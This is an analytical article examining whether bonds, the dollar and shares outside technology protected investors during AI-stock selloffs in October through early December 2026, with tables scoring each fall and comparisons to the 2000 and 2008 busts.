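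The financial crisis of 2008 raises a different problem for Saravelos's argument. GlobalCapital's *US and world economy at risk from AI bust* cites work by Brad Setser of the Council on Foreign Relations showing that foreign investors took money out of the United States then, even though the dollar rose. It rose because investors who had borrowed dollars to buy assets abroad had to buy dollars to repay their loans, not because foreigners moved their savings to the United States for safety, as many people assume. Foreigners can therefore sell American assets on a large scale without the dollar falling, if enough borrowers need to buy dollars at the same time.

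Something similar happened in March 2020, though both surges were short. In October 2026 American interest rates were near 4% and Swiss rates were zero, which made dollars less attractive to borrow than francs, so fewer investors may have been funding trades with borrowed dollars. Still, a bust severe enough to frighten lenders could set off another scramble for dollars and make the dollar rise at first, even if a milder bust made it fall.

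### April 2025

American shares and the dollar had last fallen together in April 2025. By April 9th, a week after Trump announced the tariffs, the S&P 500 had lost as much as 12%, according to City AM's *Deutsche Bank*. Treasuries and the dollar fell too, and Saravelos called the dollar's slump unusual at the time. He worried that foreign investors' losses would force them to sell more American assets, according to Pound Sterling Live's *Dollar At Risk of Confidence Crisis*.

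| Episode | American shares | Treasuries | Dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| After March 2000 | Nasdaq collapsed | Gained, after several weeks of losses | Strong for almost two years |
| Autumn 2008 | Fell | Gained | Rose |
| April 2025 | S&P 500 down as much as 12% | Fell | Fell |
| 9–16 October 2026 | Nasdaq-100 down 5.5%, S&P 500 down 1.9% | Gained | Down 0.45% |

The biggest difference from April 2025 is that Treasuries gained in October 2026. When a country's currency falls even though its bond yields are rising, higher interest is not enough to keep investors, who probably want to own less of its debt at any likely price. In October yields fell along with the dollar, and the simpler explanation seems to be that investors expected lower interest rates. Foreigners may have sold some AI shares, but there was no sign that they were avoiding the United States altogether. Investors who sold AI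 shares had American alternatives, including Treasuries.

The loss of confidence in April 2025 also faded quickly by one measure. *What Is Happening to the Dollar as a Safe Haven?* (Naked Capitalism, 2025) reports economists' estimates that the dollar's safe-haven behavior weakened in April and returned to normal in May. But later in May, a poorly received sale of 20-year Treasuries sent yields up and the dollar down again, and Saravelos described a "buyer's strike" by foreigners, Fortune (2025) reported. The dollar lost nearly 10% over 2025. By July 2026 it had recovered almost half of that, according to 金融界, so even that loss of confidence was partly reversible.

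### What a fall of half a percent can show

The dollar fell in mid-October from a high level. On 1 October it had cost 0.8366 francs, a price last seen in May 2025, according to *Devisen* (2026). *Schweizer Franken legt zu, da der US-Dollar-Index von 18-Monats-Hochs zurücksetzt* (2026) reported that the dollar index was slipping from its 18-month high by 13 October, the day before the inflation report. A currency that has risen for months often falls slightly for no particular reason.

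The dollar also fell for reasons that had little to do with AI. John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, made remarks that investors took as an argument against further rate increases, and the dollar weakened against the franc before the inflation figures came out, according to *Schweizer Franken zieht an, da der US-Dollar angesichts dovisher Fed-Signale nachgibt* (2026). Fear of a wider war with Iran, which had helped the dollar earlier in the year, also eased that week. The dollar's fall on Thursday 15 October is the easiest to attribute to AI. *Schweizer Franken gewinnt an Boden, da der US-Dollar trotz heißer Inflationsdaten zurückgeht* (2026) reported that the franc gained that day because Treasury yields were falling and worries about AI investment had made investors everywhere more cautious.

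The bigger difficulty is that the fall was small. If the dollar index has an annual volatility of 7%, which is fairly ordinary for it, one standard deviation over a week is 7% / √52, or about 1%. If weekly changes also follow a bell curve around zero, the index falls by 0.45% or more in about one week out of three. Some accounts of the selloff put the fall at 1%, but a fall at least that large would still happen in about one week out of seven.

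The dollar's 0.45% fall that week is weak evidence that the selloff was a rehearsal for an AI bust, even allowing for the rise expected of a safe haven. Suppose the dollar was still a normal safe haven, with a correlation of −0.3 between its weekly changes and those of the S&P 500, and that the S&P 500 had a weekly standard deviation of 2.2%. The S&P 500's 1.9% fall would then have predicted a rise of only about 0.25% in the dollar, and the dollar would have done at least as badly as it did in more than one in five such weeks. On these assumptions, it would take about 14 similar weeks to have a good chance of distinguishing a loss of haven status from ordinary weekly variation.

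Trading later in October gave little evidence of whether the dollar was acting as a safe haven. When AI shares came under pressure again in the week before 28 October, investors looking for safety preferred the yen and the Swiss franc, according to 金融界. The dollar rose slightly against the euro, but unrest in France had weakened the euro, so that gain was poor evidence of demand for dollars. 鲍 reported that in one session at the end of the month, the S&P 500 was down 1.28% and the dollar index was up 0.09%. Gold, which many investors also buy for safety, was down 2.44%.

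## Exxon, Eli Lilly, Walmart and the shares that rose, to 30 October

Many investors who sold AI shares in October bought other shares instead. Baystreet.ca's *Why Investors Fled to Eli Lilly, Walmart, and Energy*, a column from 2 November, named the drug maker, the supermarket chain and the oil industry as the month's refuges. On 15 October, the television host Jim Cramer had similarly recommended retailers, oil companies and makers of everyday goods, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cramer's rotation playbook* (2026). He preferred Chevron to Exxon.

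Lilly and Exxon both had good reasons to rise that had nothing to do with AI, and Walmart may have had one too. October is a guide to what investors would buy in an AI bust only if these shares rose because AI shares were falling.

### Drug sales, oil prices and a late-summer slump

Lilly's shares rose 6.6% on 29 October, the day Alphabet's collapsed. Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reported the gain alongside those of companies that had beaten profit forecasts. Lilly's third-quarter revenue was up 38.6% on a year earlier, at $24.4 billion, and the company raised the midpoint of its forecast for 2026 by 6.4%, or $5.5 billion, to about $91.5 billion. An increase of that size could explain the 6.6% rise in Lilly's shares without the fall in Alphabet's. Lilly's growth also doesn't fit Baystreet.ca's description of the October refuges as safer, slow-growing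 companies that pay dividends.

Exxon benefited from the rising oil price. Brent crude cost about $100 a barrel on 7 October and nearly $106 on 12 October, which 24/7 Wall St. (2026) attributed to the war with Iran. On 22 October oil reached its highest price since May, according to Global News' *AI stocks weigh on markets Thursday as oil rises* (2026), and by 30 October Brent was above $112. A company that spends $50 to produce a barrel makes $50 when oil sells for $100 and $62 when it sells for $112, so a 12% rise in the oil price raises its profit by almost a quarter.

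Oil companies were a hedge against the war. From share prices alone, they could easily have been mistaken for a hedge against falling AI shares, because oil happened to be rising on 22 and 30 October, when AI shares fell sharply.

Walmart is the best example of the three because its October gains did not come from new quarterly results, which it normally reports in August and November. The gains may partly have been a rebound from a late-summer slump. CME Group reported that the shares dropped in August after same-store sales (sales at shops already open a year earlier) fell well short of forecasts. High gasoline prices may also have helped by sending shoppers to cheaper stores.

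### What investors bought in mid-October

The wider market is better evidence of rotation than three companies' shares. On 9 October, nine of the S&P 500's 11 sectors rose even though chip shares were weak, according to TheStreet Pro's *A Broad Friday Rally Takes the S&P 500 Just Below Record Highs*.

Investors were also moving money between technology shares. In early trading on 12 October, the software companies ServiceNow and Salesforce were up about 4%, while several makers of optical parts for data centers were down 5% to 6%. Software shares had fallen in February because investors thought AI would replace the companies' products, so those companies would clearly benefit if AI turned out to be less powerful or slower to spread. But the brokerage Charles Schwab was trading near $94 that same week, down from $114, because investors still worried that AI agents would take its business.

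On 15 October the Dow recovered from early losses to its highest close in a month, according to *Dow Jumps To Highest Closing Level In A Month* (2026). BNN Bloomberg attributed the recovery to the move from AI into healthcare and consumer shares, while Choe (2026), in *Wall Street muscles higher despite more swings for AI stocks*, credited strong company profits. Both probably contributed, along with falling bond yields, which make borrowing cheaper and so help retailers and housebuilders whatever happens to AI.

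The Dow's whole gain for the week came on that Thursday, since the index was slightly down for the week at Wednesday's close and fell again on Friday. The Dow is also an odd measure of rotation because it has only 30 members and weights them by share price, so a $500 share counts ten times as much as a $50 share, whatever the two companies are worth.

Shares in smaller companies fell. The Russell 2000 lost 3% that week, more than the S&P 500, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026). Small-company shares had already fallen for five weeks in a row before the AI selloff, their longest losing run since 2022, so high interest rates are a likelier cause than AI. Investors were buying large companies with steady profits rather than everything outside AI.

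A rough calculation suggests that large companies outside AI rose as a group that week. AI shares lagged the rest of the S&P 500 by 8.4 percentage points, and the index lost 1.9%. If AI shares made up 40% of the index, they lost about 6.9% and the rest gained about 1.5%. The rest would have fallen only if AI shares made up less than about 23% of the index, which is hard to believe.

Every share sold has a buyer, so a "rotation" between groups of shares changes their prices without moving money from one group to the other. Companies receive money only when they sell new shares, and October's share offerings gave a small sign of changing tastes. Firmus, an Australian data-center company, pulled back from a planned listing that month, as Mathis (2026) recounted in *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?*. On 30 October, one of the worst days of the year for technology, the drug developer Bambusa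 Therapeutics raised $168.9 million.

Hedge funds may have pushed up defensive shares without wanting to own them. Many of these funds buy shares they like with borrowed money and sell short others they expect to lag. In 2026 that often meant owning chipmakers and betting against steadier businesses, such as drug makers and food companies. When such a fund cuts its risk, it sells the chipmakers and buys back the shares it had sold short, which pushes up the prices of those shares. As with the funds that had bet against Treasuries, this buying stops once the funds have closed their positions.

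### How an index falls while most of its shares rise

An index weighted by company value can fall even when most of its shares rise. Suppose an index has five companies, one worth $400 billion and four worth $150 billion each, for a total of $1,000 billion. If the large company falls 10%, it loses $40 billion. If the other four each rise 3%, together they gain $18 billion. The index falls 2.2%, to $978 billion.

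An equal-weight index, which counts each company the same, would have risen by 0.4%, the plain average of one fall of 10% and four rises of 3%. To keep the ordinary index level, the four smaller companies would have had to gain 6.7% each:

gain needed from the rest = fall in the large company × its weight / (1 − its weight)

The 29 October session was very close to this example. Four out of five shares in the S&P 500 rose, but Alphabet fell 12.6% and the index lost 0.3%. If Alphabet made up about 5% of the index, its fall alone took about 0.63% off the index, so the other companies gained roughly 0.3% on average. Fortune likewise reported that the index would have risen without Alphabet.

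Pension savers with an ordinary index fund also own a lot of AI shares, so they would lose money in a rotation that left most companies better off.

### Alphabet on Thursday, Intel on Friday

On 22 October the S&P 500 fell 1.2%, slightly more than on 14 October, and the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.6%, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). Shares then recovered. Anthropic's filing for its planned share listing showed soaring revenue, which briefly revived enthusiasm for AI, according to Lang and Uberti's *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (2026). On Wednesday 28 October the Fed left interest rates unchanged and the main indexes edged up.

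Alphabet reported its results that evening. It had grown more slowly than analysts expected and had spent more than $51 billion in three months on property and equipment. Its free cash flow, the money left from running the business after such purchases, was negative. On Thursday its shares had their worst day on record. Marketplace's *Inside Big Tech companies' big slump this week* (2026) put the loss at $500 billion.

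According to *The AI Collapse Is Here* (Waters, 2026), that was the second-largest one-day loss in value of any American company, after Nvidia's in January 2025.

Amazon then reported that it had burned through $42.4 billion of cash over 12 months. Intel forecast a fourth-quarter profit of 25 cents a share, when analysts had expected 45 cents. Its shares fell 28.6% on Friday, their worst day since 1974, while its rival AMD fell 10.9% and Nvidia 4.2%. "This has been one of the worst tech earnings seasons in memory," the market analyst Adam Crisafulli wrote in a note quoted in CBS News' *Tech stocks crushed as Nasdaq tumbles more than 600 points*. The Nasdaq Composite finished its worst month in more than a year.

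| | Week to 16 October | Thursday 29 October | Friday 30 October | Week to 30 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.9% | −0.3% | −1.8% | −0.6% |
| Dow | +0.7% | −0.3% | −1.1% | −0.9% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −4.5% | −1.4% | −2.9% | −2.0% |
| 10-year yield at the end | 5.09% | 4.94% | 4.93% | 4.93% |

Demand for AI contributed to the trouble at both Google and Intel. Google's search advertising slowed partly because people were using its AI mode, according to Lang and Uberti. Intel expected weak sales of personal computers because the AI boom had made memory chips so expensive. In an AI bust, memory would get cheaper, which would help computer makers and, eventually, Intel. The cash that Alphabet and Amazon were burning fits better with the view that the selloff was a rehearsal for a bust, since it raises the question of how long they can keep spending.

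Investors distinguished between AI companies. Adam Turnquist, a strategist at LPL Financial, argued in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Falls Another 747 Points as Intel Is Way Outside* that Apple did better than its large rivals in October because it owns fewer expensive assets and still produces plenty of cash. Earlier in the month, David Lebovitz of JPMorgan had also seen investors starting to "differentiate between players, business models and financing approaches". That would be healthier than a general flight from AI.

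On Friday, unlike Thursday, investors sold companies outside technology that suffer in a downturn. On Thursday the payments company Mastercard had risen 4.2% and Norwegian Cruise Line 13.4%, and both depend on people spending freely. Norwegian had reported good results, but investors who expected a recession would have been unlikely to rush to buy a cruise line. On Friday Bank of America fell 2.2%, Delta Air Lines 1.8% and American Express 1.4%, while Coca-Cola rose 1.4% and Chevron 1.7%.

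Friday's pattern is therefore closer to what a serious AI bust might look like, but one day is weak evidence, and other news was also moving prices. A higher oil price hurts airlines, and North Korean hackers had reportedly stolen $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The shares that rose most included the drug makers Regeneron, up 13.2%, and AstraZeneca, up 6.9% (24/7 Wall St., 2026), but gains that large usually come from company news.

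The Dow also stopped offering protection, slightly trailing the S&P 500 in the last week of the month after beating it by 2.6 percentage points in the week to 16 October. Even after the selloff, the S&P 500 was only 3.1% below its record, according to Salina Post's *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026).

### Bonds rose on both days, but gold fell

The 10-year yield fell from 5.05% on Wednesday evening to about 4.93% on Friday, which raised the price of a 10-year Treasury by roughly 0.9%. The S&P 500 lost 2.1% over the two days. A portfolio of 60% shares and 40% Treasuries would have lost about 0.9%.

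Fortune pointed to cheaper oil and mixed economic reports as reasons for Thursday's fall of 11 basis points in yields. But Brent crude fell by only 0.8%. Household incomes had grown less than expected, which tends to lower yields, while economic growth may have picked up and a measure of inflation had worsened, both of which tend to raise them. These factors don't obviously explain the whole fall, so worry about AI probably contributed.

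Bonds gained on Friday even though oil rose, which Kiplinger attributed to a search for safety. The two-year yield fell 6.4 basis points, the 10-year 5.8 and the 30-year only 1.9. On the morning of 15 October, the 30-year yield had fallen almost as much as the 10-year. Friday's pattern fits investors expecting a weaker economy and lower Fed rates for a few years. If they had instead expected AI companies to borrow less, the 30-year yield should have fallen at least as much as the others.

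The supply argument might have failed that day because a hyperscaler that burns cash and keeps building has to borrow more. Bad results can therefore increase the supply of bonds, and they reduce it only once they persuade the company to cut its spending.

Treasuries were the only usual haven that clearly gained that Friday. The dollar barely moved, if 鲍's late-October snapshot is from the same day, as its share figures suggest. Gold closed down 3.3%, according to Waters, although falling yields normally help it. Investors with heavy losses sometimes sell gold to raise cash, as many did in March 2020, but one day's price can't show whether they did so here.

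### Shares outside technology after March 2000

The internet bust is the best historical test of whether rotation lasts. These are approximate returns, including dividends, for the S&P 500 and four of its sectors.

| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | Three years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | −41% | −26% | −37% | −73% |
| Healthcare | +37% | −12% | −19% | −2% |
| Everyday consumer goods | +17% | −6% | −4% | +5% |
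| Energy | +16% | −10% | −11% | −8% |
| Whole S&P 500 | −9% | −12% | −22% | −37% |

In 2000 investors rotated much as they did in October 2026, and they made money in the sectors that include Lilly, Walmart and Exxon. In the next two years all three sectors lost money as the economy went into recession and accounting scandals shook confidence in company profits. But an investor who held them for all three years nearly broke even, while one who held technology shares lost almost three-quarters of their money.

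Part of the reason is that these shares were cheap in March 2000, after investors had ignored them for two years in favor of internet companies. Something similar may have been true in 2026, when more than a third of S&P 500 companies were down for the year in early October even though the index had risen.

Individual companies were much less reliable than sectors. Walmart's shares were expensive at the start of 2000 and lost more than a fifth of their value that year, even though its shops did well. Eli Lilly's shares fell about 30% on one day that August, after a court shortened the patent on its antidepressant Prozac, but still ended the year higher.

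### If households lose wealth, jobs and credit

The 2001 recession was mild for consumers. House prices kept rising, the Fed cut rates quickly and household spending continued to grow. Companies that sold to the public therefore kept most of their customers, as they must if a rotation into their shares is to last.

A larger loss of wealth could change that. Economists often estimate that households cut their yearly spending by about three cents for every dollar they lose on shares. If American households lost $10 trillion, they would spend about $300 billion less a year, the same drop in spending as if hyperscalers cut their investment by a quarter. Companies would then lay off workers, who would also spend less.

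October's losses were far too small to start this process. On the same estimate, even Alphabet's $500 billion loss in market value would lower spending by at most $15 billion a year, about 0.05% of output. Investors could buy shares in Mastercard and cruise lines the same day because the selloff had not yet affected those companies' customers.

Credit could spread the damage faster. Lenders that lose money on neoclouds such as CoreWeave may tighten lending to everyone, and small companies would be hurt first. Bank shares and the Russell 2000 would then be better warning signs than Walmart. Bank and small-company shares were both weak in October, but at least some of that was due to high interest rates and Bank of America's disappointing results, which ABC News reported on 14 October.

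Defensive sectors fell in the 2008 financial crisis, when wealth, jobs and credit all shrank together. Every sector of the S&P 500 fell that year, with energy down about 35%, healthcare 23% and everyday consumer goods 15%. Walmart was one of only two companies in the Dow whose shares rose, because shoppers with less money looked for lower prices.

Of the three October refuges, Walmart would again be the most likely to hold up in a deep bust. Exxon would suffer from weaker demand for oil unless the war kept supplies short. Lilly is harder to judge. People don't stop taking insulin in a recession, but much of its recent growth has come from weight-loss drugs, which many patients pay for themselves, and Americans who lose their jobs often lose their health insurance.

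## November and early December 2026: a larger fall tests the pattern

AI shares fell much further in November than in October. The S&P 500 closed at a record 7,819 on 6 October (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum*, 2026) and ended the month 3.1% below that level. By 20 November it was 11.6% below the record, and the Nasdaq Composite was 18% below its own. If October previewed an AI bust, this larger fall should have brought a bigger bond rally, a weaker dollar and more buying of shares outside technology.

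| Date | S&P 500 | 10-year yield | Dollar index | Brent crude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October | 7,802 | 5.29% | about 102.3 | $100 |
| 30 October | about 7,577 | 4.93% | – | above $112 |
| 5 November | 7,354 | – | 101.6 | – |
| 12 November | 7,592 | 5.10% | 103.2 | $96 |
| 19 November | 7,176 | 5.05% | 103.9 | – |
| 20 November | 6,910 | as low as 4.91% | about 103.8 | – |
| 4 December | 7,297 | 5.02% | – | $92 |

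### The panic of 5 November

Democrats won important races in the midterm elections of 3 November, and investors worried that governments would order pauses on new data centers, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI wipeout erases post-election rally* (2026). By late morning on 5 November, the chipmaker AMD had fallen more than 15% and CoreWeave 14.9%. The S&P 500 closed down 4.4% and the Nasdaq Composite 5.5%, while the VIX volatility index jumped 70% to 28.18. "This is a true panic," the fund manager Jay Hatfield said in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026).

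This was a better test than most of October's falls because investors were worried about AI construction itself. Bank of America's explanation for falling yields starts with a drop in AI investment, which a government-ordered pause would cause directly.

Some safe havens gained, with the yen up about 0.5% against the dollar and gold futures up 0.6%. The Australian dollar, which tends to fall when investors worry about global growth, lost 1.1%. The dollar index rose only 0.07%, according to 每日经济新闻's *美元指数涨0.07%报101.59* (2026). Two-year and 10-year Treasury yields fell over the week, according to Robin Brooks's *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026).

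The selling spread from chipmakers to the rest of the market that day, and investors did not rotate into other industries. All 11 sectors of the S&P 500 fell, and the Dow lost 3.4%. A few companies with good results, including the handbag maker Tapestry, had risen sharply in the morning.

By 11 November the S&P 500 had regained almost four-fifths of that day's loss.

### From Nvidia's change of chief to the low of 20 November

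On 12 November Nvidia announced that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned. Its shares fell as much as 14% at the open and closed down 4.3%, while AMD rose 5.9% and Broadcom 5.5%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). Investors evidently expected Nvidia's customers to buy from its rivals rather than stop buying chips.

Bonds fell that day, as investors reacted more to oil and the Fed than to Nvidia. The 10-year yield rose to 5.10%, from 4.98% on Tuesday evening (the bond market was closed on Wednesday for Veterans Day). Oil had jumped after President Trump dampened hopes of a deal with Iran, and traders put the odds of a Fed rate increase in December at about 91%.

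That began a seven-session losing streak for the S&P 500, its longest since the start of the pandemic in 2020. On Monday 16 November the yen gained as investors looked for safety, but bonds gave little protection, according to ActionForex's *Yen Leads, Aussie Sinks as AI Selloff Spreads* (2026). Nvidia was due to report results on Tuesday evening, and the S&P 500 lost another 2.2% over the following two sessions.

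Anthropic went public on Thursday 19 November at $83 a share and closed about 17% higher, but it lost much of that gain on Friday. Reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining Nvidia's accounting sent Nvidia down 14%, and this time its rivals AMD, Broadcom and the memory maker Micron fell too, each by more than 10%. The S&P 500 fell 3.7%. Its weekly loss was the worst since April 2025, according to *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026).

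Treasuries cushioned the fall in shares on Friday. The 10-year yield dropped as much as 14 basis points, to 4.91%, as investors "fled to the safety of government bonds", in the words of Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). A fall of that size raises the bond's price by about 1.1%. In a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% Treasuries, that gain would have offset roughly a fifth of the day's loss on shares.

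### "No flight to safety"

"There should be a flight to safety and I don't see it," Bruce Lee, who runs the investment firm Keebeck Wealth Management, said that weekend (Brady, 2026, *The stock market faces a worrying scenario*). The 10-year yield was still near 5% on 23 November and mortgage rates were above 7.3%. Lee worried that companies and homebuyers would face high borrowing costs while their share portfolios shrank.

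Lee cites the level of the yield, but a flight to safety shows up as a fall in the yield. Whether there was such a flight depends on the starting date. Between 7 October and the low of 20 November, the 10-year yield fell by 38 basis points, enough to raise the bond's price by about 3%. Between 30 October and 20 November, it fell by only two basis points, even though the S&P 500 lost 8.8%. By 4 December, the yield was nine basis points higher than on 30 October and shares were 3.7% lower, so an investor who held shares and bought Treasuries on 30 October as protection had lost money on both, before interest.

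Brady's column gave several reasons why Treasuries might have lost their appeal. Inflation was persistent, the national debt had reached $40 trillion, and foreigners were buying less of it. America's trading partners bought 60% less in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. Japan, the largest foreign holder, had cut its buying by 99%, and South Korea and Taiwan had sold more than they bought. Lee partly blamed the trade war, because Washington was starting disputes with the countries that lend it money.

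A 99% cut in purchases means Japan had almost stopped adding to its Treasuries, not that it was selling them, and the figures end in August. Investors knew most of this on 7 October, when the 10-year yield was higher than at any time in November, and they had known about the debt for years. These are good reasons for yields to be high, but they don't explain why yields stopped falling after October.

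They could still matter in a bust. South Korea and Taiwan earn many of their dollars by selling chips. If AI companies ordered fewer, those countries would have fewer dollars to invest in Treasuries, just when American investors wanted the extra safety.

The Fed better explains the rise in yields in November. It had left rates unchanged on 28 October, but a strong jobs report on 6 November and the minutes of its October meeting convinced traders that it would raise them in December. Yields rose even though Brent crude fell from above $112 at the end of October to about $96 on 12 November, which should have lowered them.

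### Did AI push up long-term yields in the first place?

Brooks treated the selloff after the midterms as a natural experiment on why long-term yields were high. Some economists blamed hyperscalers' borrowing, while he blamed government deficits. If hyperscalers' borrowing were the cause, he argued, the prospect of fewer data centers should have brought yields down.

He looked at the "10y10y forward", the interest rate that bond prices imply for a ten-year loan starting ten years from now. Ignoring compounding, it can be worked out from two ordinary yields:

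10y10y forward ≈ 2 × 20-year yield − 10-year yield

This rate excludes investors' expectations of the Fed over the next decade. In the week of 5 November the two-year and 10-year yields fell, but the forward rate did not. Brooks concluded that investors were demanding extra interest because of the government's finances. He had already doubted the AI explanation because companies' borrowing, relative to their saving, was far below its level in the internet boom.

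One week is little evidence, and the election that caused the selloff may also have changed what investors expected of government spending and taxes. Over a longer part of the AI selloff, from 7 October to 20 November, distant rates did fall. The 30-year yield fell from about 5.67% to about 5.36%. Together with the 10-year yields on those dates, this implies that the rate for a 20-year loan starting in 2036 fell from about 5.9% to about 5.6%. Cheaper oil may have been part of the reason.

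If Brooks is right, an AI bust would lower short- and medium-term yields but leave the longest ones high. Treasuries would still offer some protection, but the government would still pay a lot to borrow for 30 years.

### The dollar rose

The dollar rose, contrary to what October's selloff had led many strategists to expect. Its index climbed from 101.6 on 5 November to about 103.8 on 20 November, a gain of 2.2%, while the S&P 500 lost 6%. The dollar index reached 104.3 on 23 November, according to Xinhua's *美元指数23日上涨* (2026), well above its October high.

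The dollar did not behave much like a safe haven either. On 20 November, the worst day for shares after 5 November, the yen gained about 0.8% against the dollar and the Swiss franc 0.6%, while the dollar index slipped about 0.1%. The index then rose 0.5% on 23 November, when futures pointed to a rebound in shares. One of its largest gains, 0.74%, came on 6 November after the strong jobs report, according to 东方财富网's *美元指数6日大幅上涨* (2026).

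In November investors became surer that the Fed would raise interest rates, which explains these moves better than fear does. This fits the view of Wells Fargo's Erik Nelson, who had said that falling technology shares would not weaken the dollar unless they also changed what investors expected from the Fed. The dollar might still fall in an AI bust that forced the Fed to cut rates.

The dollar's rise reduced losses for foreign investors. A euro bought $1.126 on 6 October, according to 每日经济新闻's *美元指数6日下跌* (2026), and $1.097 on 20 November. A European who held the S&P 500 unhedged therefore lost about 9.3% in euros, compared with 11.6% in dollars. Deutsche Bank's George Saravelos had worried that the dollar would stop offering this protection when trouble started in American shares, but it still did so this time.

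October's pattern briefly returned on 25 November. Share prices, Treasury yields and gold fell together in early trading despite strong growth and persistent inflation, according to ActionForex's *AI Selloff Returns Despite Strong US Data* (2026). The dollar weakened later that day, but two days later it rose again and the 10-year yield jumped almost ten basis points.

### Shares outside technology

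On 17 November all 11 sectors fell, as they had on 5 November. Utilities, which investors usually count as defensive, lost 1.6%, and the health insurer UnitedHealth lost more than 4%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). Energy fell the least, by 0.5%.

Three days later, makers and sellers of everyday goods gained 0.7% as a group while the other ten sectors fell. Walmart rose 1.5%, but it had raised its full-year forecast the day before. Technology lost 7.1%. If technology made up about 35% of the S&P 500, the rest of the index lost about 1.9% on average, which is still a bad day.

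Part of the trouble was that AI had spread into industries that once had little to do with it, so an investor who bought utilities or Caterpillar as a refuge from AI would have added to their exposure. Utilities sell electricity to data centers, and they had led the market up on 6 October with a gain of 3%. Caterpillar makes construction machinery and generators, and so much of its growth came from data centers that its shares traded like an AI company's. They fell about 28% in the month to 20 November.

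Investors who need cash or want to take less risk also sell whatever they own. Bénédicte Lowe, a strategist at the French bank BNP Paribas, told Xinhua that "no market can weather a proper unwind of the tech trade". November's two worst days support her view. When AI shares fell by less, the rest of the market often did much better.

Friday 4 December was one of those better days. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.4% and technology shares fell 3.8%, but five of the 11 sectors rose and health care held up well, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). On the same assumption about technology's weight, the rest of the S&P 500 fell only about 0.2%. Falls in AI shares still erased the market's gain for the week, according to AP's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

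### Was November a fair test?

The causes Brady listed for the fall included trade tensions, the midterms and inflation, as well as AI spending and the turmoil at Nvidia. Rising interest rates hurt both shares and bonds, so they could have offset a bond rally that AI fears alone would have caused.

The midterms are less of a problem for the test than they appear, because investors feared them largely for what they might do to data centers. It is harder to say whether Nvidia's troubles were a problem for AI as a whole or only for Nvidia. A chief executive's departure and an accounting inquiry can ruin one company without reducing demand for AI. Investors seemed to see the troubles as Nvidia's alone on 12 November, but by 20 November they were selling the whole industry.

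Even the market moves that fit the view that October previewed an AI bust have other possible explanations. On 4 December the 10-year yield fell from 5.08% to 5.02% after media reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. But that morning the government had also reported that the economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 85,000.

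According to Brooks's figures, employers had added 95,000 more jobs than expected a month earlier, and the two-year yield rose by five basis points. The December report fell 91,000 short of expectations. A response of similar size would account for nearly all of that day's fall of six basis points in the 10-year yield. After the report, traders also cut the number of rate increases they expected in 2027 from three to two, a change that may have had little to do with OpenAI.

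The clearest case for AI's influence is 20 November, when AI shares fell very sharply and traders were already nearly certain of a December rate increase. Even then, a University of Michigan survey showed that households' inflation expectations for the coming year had dropped to 3.7%, from 4.7% in October, which also helps bonds.

A real AI bust would also coincide with elections, wars and jobs reports, so a test without other news would not be very realistic. November shows that the prospect of a Fed rate increase can cancel much of the protection that Treasuries offer, but it is a poor guide to a bust in which the Fed is free to cut rates.

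### Were profits still growing?

In late November, optimists argued that the fall was not a bust because analysts were still raising their profit forecasts, whereas profits had collapsed in earlier busts. On this view, shares had become cheaper while the businesses stayed healthy. The S&P 500 traded at about 19 times expected earnings in early October. Even if those expectations had only held steady, it traded at less than 17 times expected earnings on 20 November.

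The trouble with this argument is that forecasts would be expected to rise in the first two months of a selloff whether or not a bust had begun. In 2000 analysts went on raising their forecasts for months after the Nasdaq peaked in March. Cisco, which sold internet equipment and was briefly the world's most valuable company, was still reporting revenue growth of more than 60% that autumn. Its orders collapsed a few months later, and in 2001 it wrote off more than $2 billion of equipment and parts that it could not sell.

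Forecasts for chipmakers also depend on their customers' spending plans, which depend on AI companies' revenue. OpenAI's flat sales were early evidence that some of the forecasts were too high. Investors who no longer believed them would have considered shares at 17 times expected earnings more expensive than that ratio suggested.

### Scoring the falls

The table below scores the main AI-led falls on the three signals. A dash means there is no clear reading.

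| Date | Nasdaq Composite | Did the 10-year yield fall? | Did the dollar fall? | Did most shares outside technology rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 October | more than −1% on the 8th | Yes | Barely | Yes, on the 9th |
| 14 October | −1.9% | No, about flat | No | No |
| 16 October | −2.5% (Nasdaq-100) | No, about flat | Yes | Probably not |
| 22 October | −2.6% | – | – | – |
| 29 October | −1.4% | Yes | – | Yes |
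| 30 October | −2.9% | Yes | No | Mixed |
| 5 November | −5.5% | Yes, over the week | No | No |
| 16 November | −2.7% (Nasdaq-100 futures) | Little, in early trading | No | – |
| 20 November | −5.3% | Yes | Barely | No |
| 4 December | −2.4% | Yes | – | About half |

No fall clearly showed all three moves: lower bond yields, a weaker dollar and higher prices for shares outside technology. Bonds have the best record, with lower yields in six of the nine falls that have a reading, but nine coin flips would give at least six heads about a quarter of the time. The dollar clearly fell only once. Shares outside technology clearly rose twice, both times in milder falls.

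The row for 14 October is the most surprising, because analysts called that day a preview of an AI selloff, yet none of the three parts of the pattern was present at the close. The pattern they described appeared for a few hours that afternoon, and again on Thursday 15 October, when yields and the dollar fell and the Dow rose 1.1%. Thursday would count as a match on all three, except that the Nasdaq Composite rose slightly.

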